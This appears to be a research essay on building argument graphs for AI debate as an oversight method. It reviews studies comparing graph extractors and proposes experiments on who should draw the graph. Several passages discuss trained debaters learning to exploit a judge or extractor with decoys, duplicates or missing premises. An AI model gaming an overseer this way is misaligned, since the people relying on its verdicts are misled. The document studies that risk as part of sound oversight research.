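Han and colleagues compared two ways of building a graph from the same debates, using 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six datasets. The questions include whether a reply on the forum ChangeMyView changed the original poster's mind, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won at the U.S. Supreme Court, and how Wikipedia editors decided to handle an article proposed for deletion. The researchers removed announcements of the outcome from the transcripts.

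One method was Freedman and colleagues' ArgLLM, in which a model writes its own arguments for and against each claim. The other was Han and colleagues' Qnt-Arg, which organises the graph around the speakers. A single model plays each speaker in turn. It reads the whole transcript and that speaker's contributions, then writes one first-layer argument for or against the proposed answer. In the second layer, it writes two more arguments for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking first-layer arguments of its choice. Both systems compute the verdict with DF-QuAD, though the full version of Qnt-Arg also weights the edges.

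| Method (graphs have two layers) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Counting how many speakers favour the answer, without a formula | 71.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, without its two additions | 72.4% |
| A judge model that reads only Qnt-Arg's arguments | 73.9% |
| The same model answering directly from the transcript | 74.4% |
| A judge model that reads Qnt-Arg's arguments and graph | 75.1% |
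| A second model answering directly from the transcript | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, complete | 78.4% |

The complete system beats ArgLLM by almost 14 points, but much of this lead comes from two additions that ArgLLM lacks. The system takes the root's base strength from a second model, Perplexity Decider, which was right 77.0% of the time without any graph. It also scores each argument separately from its link to the claim above, whereas ArgLLM gives a single score for both. Without these additions, Qnt-Arg scores 72.4%, which is 2 points below the direct answer but about 8 points above ArgLLM's 64.6%. This 8-point lead is the nearest available estimate of what building the graph around the speakers adds.

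In effect, the study compares two sets of instructions for an extractor, because one model, rather than any debater, wrote both kinds of graph. That model could also add reasons that the speakers never gave. The study therefore doesn't estimate what changing the author would do.

Much of the 8 points may also come from counting the speakers on each side. ArgLLM gives the root one supporter and one attacker whatever happened in the discussion. If seven of nine Wikipedia editors want to delete an article, Qnt-Arg can give the answer "delete" seven supporters and two attackers. Counting speakers was almost as accurate as the version of Qnt-Arg without the additions. In an AI debate with one debater on each side, this count is always a tie, so the benefit of organising the graph by speaker could be much smaller.

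The study also gives little evidence that a judge benefits from seeing the edges. The judge that saw the graph did slightly better than the one that read only the arguments, but it also received Perplexity Decider's estimate of the answer. It would have done even better by copying that estimate.

Still, edges do change individual verdicts. One question was whether the side in favour of performance-enhancing drugs in sport had gained more audience support in a public debate. Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.385. In Qnt-Arg's graph, two second-layer arguments attacked arguments against "yes". Without those two edges, "yes" ended at 0.49. With them, it ended at 0.53, which gave the correct verdict. Han and colleagues chose this example to show the system working, so it isn't evidence of how common such reversals are. They found that the graph helped most when Perplexity Decider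 was unsure. When its confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

The questions are another reason for caution. Most are about who won or what a group decided, and a dishonest debater can win. A system that predicts well which side persuaded an audience may be bad at finding the side that told the truth. The people in these debates also didn't know that a model would turn their words into a graph, so they had no reason to phrase their arguments to exploit the model.

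### Models agree more about edges than about rankings

If different extractors drew nearly the same graph, the choice of extractor would matter little. *GRASP* tested part of this with six models and 300 AI-written debates. When the models ranked a debate's arguments from strongest to weakest, two models disagreed on the order of about a third of all pairs of arguments. The researchers then had each model score how strongly every argument attacks every other, and used a formula to turn the scores into a ranking. This reduced the disagreement to 19%. Explaining the intended standard to the models and asking for a direct ranking didn't have the same effect, and in debates with alternating turns it raised the disagreement from 35% to 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

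This supports asking extractors narrow questions, such as "Does this claim attack that one, and how strongly?", and using a formula to compute the overall result. But the study covered only attacks, and all six models received the same ready-made arguments, so it didn't test whether they would divide or word the claims the same way.

The models still disagreed about many edges. On average, only about half of them agreed on which argument was most heavily attacked. In one debate, some models rated 95–98% of pairs as at least a slight attack, while others rated only 50–65% that way. On human-written pages that pair each point with a counterpoint, the models ranked the counterpoint as the strongest attack only 23% of the time and among the top five 67% of the time. Other arguments on the page may also have been good objections, so the 23% figure probably understates how well the models did.

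Agreement also doesn't make a ranking useful for picking a winner. On 5,717 online debates, the GRASP formula identified the side that human voters found more convincing 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. That test used an older, smaller model to score the attacks. Withstanding attack and persuading people are both different from being right, and the researchers argue that they also differ from each other.

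### Combining several extractors

These results suggest that several extractors should start from the same list of claims and judge the edges separately. Somebody still has to write that list, so the extractors share only part of the control over the graph's structure.

The combining rule can also decide the verdict. Suppose three extractors read the bridge debate and disagree about Bob's point.

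| Graph | Steel attacks the test | Steel attacks the root | Final strength of the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor A | Yes | Yes | 0.36 |
| Extractor B | Yes | No | 0.66 |
| Extractor C | No | Yes | 0.60 |
| Majority vote on each edge | Yes | Yes | 0.36 |

The bridge is safe in two of the three extractors' graphs. But each attack also appears in two of the three, so a majority vote on the edges keeps every attack and produces a graph in which the bridge is unsafe. Weighting each edge by its share of the votes avoids this sudden switch. Each attack from Bob's point then has a strength of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The test's score falls to 0.48 and the root's ends at 0.54, close enough to the threshold that readers can see the verdict is doubtful.

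Some evidence suggests that merging graphs works better than voting on verdicts. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had three small models each write arguments for and against claims with known answers. It compared merging the arguments into one graph with computing a verdict from each model's graph and taking a majority vote. With one layer of arguments and the root fixed at 0.5, merging was more accurate on all three sets of claims.

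| Claims about | Vote on three separate graphs | One merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| Questions that need several steps | 66.1% | 69.5% |
| Medicine | 56.8% | 58.0% |

These models came up with their own arguments, so a merged graph also contained more reasons, whereas extractors reading the same transcript should all find the same ones. Merging near-duplicate arguments lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average compared with keeping every argument. Repetition may be a sign that a reason is good when three models give it independently, but not when Alice describes her load test in five ways.

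The extractors should probably not discuss their graphs before submitting them. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had models debate questions over several rounds and found that their answers became less independent. Majority accuracy improved only a little, while unanimous wrong answers were more common than when models only reflected on their answers. If extractors behave similarly, discussion could remove the disagreements that show which edges are doubtful.

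### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same debates, on questions with known answers, and change only who draws the graph. It needs at least five arrangements:

1. The judge reads the transcript without a graph.
2. Each debater draws its own case and its attacks on the opponent's, and a program joins the two graphs.
3. The judge draws the graph.
4. An extractor draws the graph.
5. An extractor drafts the graph, the debaters propose corrections, and the judge rules on the ones they dispute.

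The comparison should vary only who draws the graph. One separate model should score the claims in every graph without knowing who drew it, and the root should always start at 0.5. Otherwise, differences in scoring could outweigh the effect of authorship. In Han and colleagues' study, replacing the second model's estimate with 0.5 lowered performance by 3.7 points. In Ng and colleagues' study, letting a stronger model score the root raised performance by about 13 points on average.

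Wording affects the scores too, so the researchers should run a second version in which every graph author receives the same list of claims and draws only the edges. If the verdicts differ in the first version but not in the second, the differences come from choosing and wording the claims. To test graphs that debaters build move by move, the researchers need to run new debates on the same questions, because declaring a claim changes what the opponent says next.

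The questions must be ones that debate can help with. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. If neither is true, all five arrangements might fail for reasons unrelated to the graph. Programming problems are convenient because running the program shows whether an answer is correct.

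The experiment should include human judges as well as models. Carro and colleagues asked people for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, let each of them read only one debate, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The same design would show whether people draw graphs that favour what they already believed.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many debates. Suppose two arrangements lead to opposite verdicts in 20% of debates and one is 5 points more accurate. Model judges can judge every debate under both arrangements, so researchers using them would need about 625 debates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,900. If the judges are people who each judge only one debate, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 people per arrangement, and a 10-point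 difference about 370. Carro and colleagues had 507 human judgments across five experiments, so a study of that size could detect only large effects.

### Training debaters against each arrangement

Untrained debaters may never find the tricks that make it risky to let debaters declare the graph or to use an extractor. The second stage should therefore train a separate pair of debaters under each arrangement, rewarding them for winning.

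Kenton and colleagues provide a model for this. They kept the judge unchanged during training and used the true answers only to check, at regular points, how accurate the judge's decisions were. If debaters win more often while the judge becomes less accurate, they are learning to exploit the judge. The extractor should stay unchanged too, and the debaters should face the same word limits in every arrangement. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting the judge, but also left the critic less room to explain itself.

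After training, each pair of debaters should argue under all five arrangements. If debaters trained with an extractor mislead it but lose their advantage when the judge draws the graph, they have learned the extractor's weaknesses. If they do equally well under every arrangement, they have probably just become more persuasive.

### What to measure

Besides overall accuracy, the study should report how often two authors' graphs of the same debate lead to opposite verdicts, since this most directly measures whether authorship matters. Each author should also graph some debates twice, to show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation between one author's attempts.

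Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one should be counted as separate errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting wrong answers does more harm in training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In the three model pairs for which debate worked in that paper, debate cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the rejection of right ones roughly unchanged.

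Effort includes the judge's time, the number of disputed corrections and the computation the graph requires. With Ng and colleagues' two-layer graphs, the scoring model read about 25 times as much text as the judge of an ordinary debate, and the gain over one-layer graphs was about 1 point. Much of that text was repeated because their program scored each argument separately.

To measure how faithful a graph is, several people who know the subject should draw reference graphs from the transcript without knowing the verdicts. The researchers can then calculate precision, recall and F1 for the edges, as Sanayei and colleagues did. They should also check whether each graph gives the same verdict as the reference graphs, because one missing edge can affect the verdict more than ten others. A model shouldn't check the graphs alone, since it may mark correct graphs as wrong, as Bąba and Chudziak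 found.

The researchers should keep every raw output, including the ones their program can't read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which discussion between two AI judges appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the program recorded answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't count how often this happened. In a graph experiment, an unreadable attack could similarly disappear and be mistaken for one the extractor had left out.

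### Which results would favour each position

The case for debater-declared graphs would be much stronger if judges using them stayed accurate throughout the debaters' training, especially on questions whose arguments are too long for a judge or extractor to map well. Opponents would also have to catch most of the duplicates, decoys and missing premises. If accuracy fell as the debaters learned to exploit the formula, declared graphs would be an unsafe basis for verdicts, even if they had worked well with untrained debaters.

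A test of judge-built graphs should compare a judge's accuracy when drawing the graph with the same judge's accuracy when reading an extractor's. Higher accuracy when drawing would show that drawing improves the judge's understanding, but the improvement would also have to appear among judges who started with the wrong belief. If those judges mostly drew graphs that supported their original answer, the graphs would only make their mistaken belief look well reasoned.

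An extractor would be the best choice if its graphs matched the reference graphs about as well as the experts' graphs matched one another, and still did after debaters had trained against it. It could be the best choice even with slightly lower accuracy if it saved the judge a lot of time. A large drop in accuracy after training would count against using its graph unchecked. If corrections then restored most of the accuracy and the judge had to rule on only a few of them, the shared arrangement would be better.

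The graph might also not help at all. Without its additions, Qnt-Arg was less accurate than the same model answering directly, so judges who read only the transcript could do as well as judges given any of the graphs. In that case, a graph might still help people find out why a judge went wrong, but it shouldn't decide the verdict.
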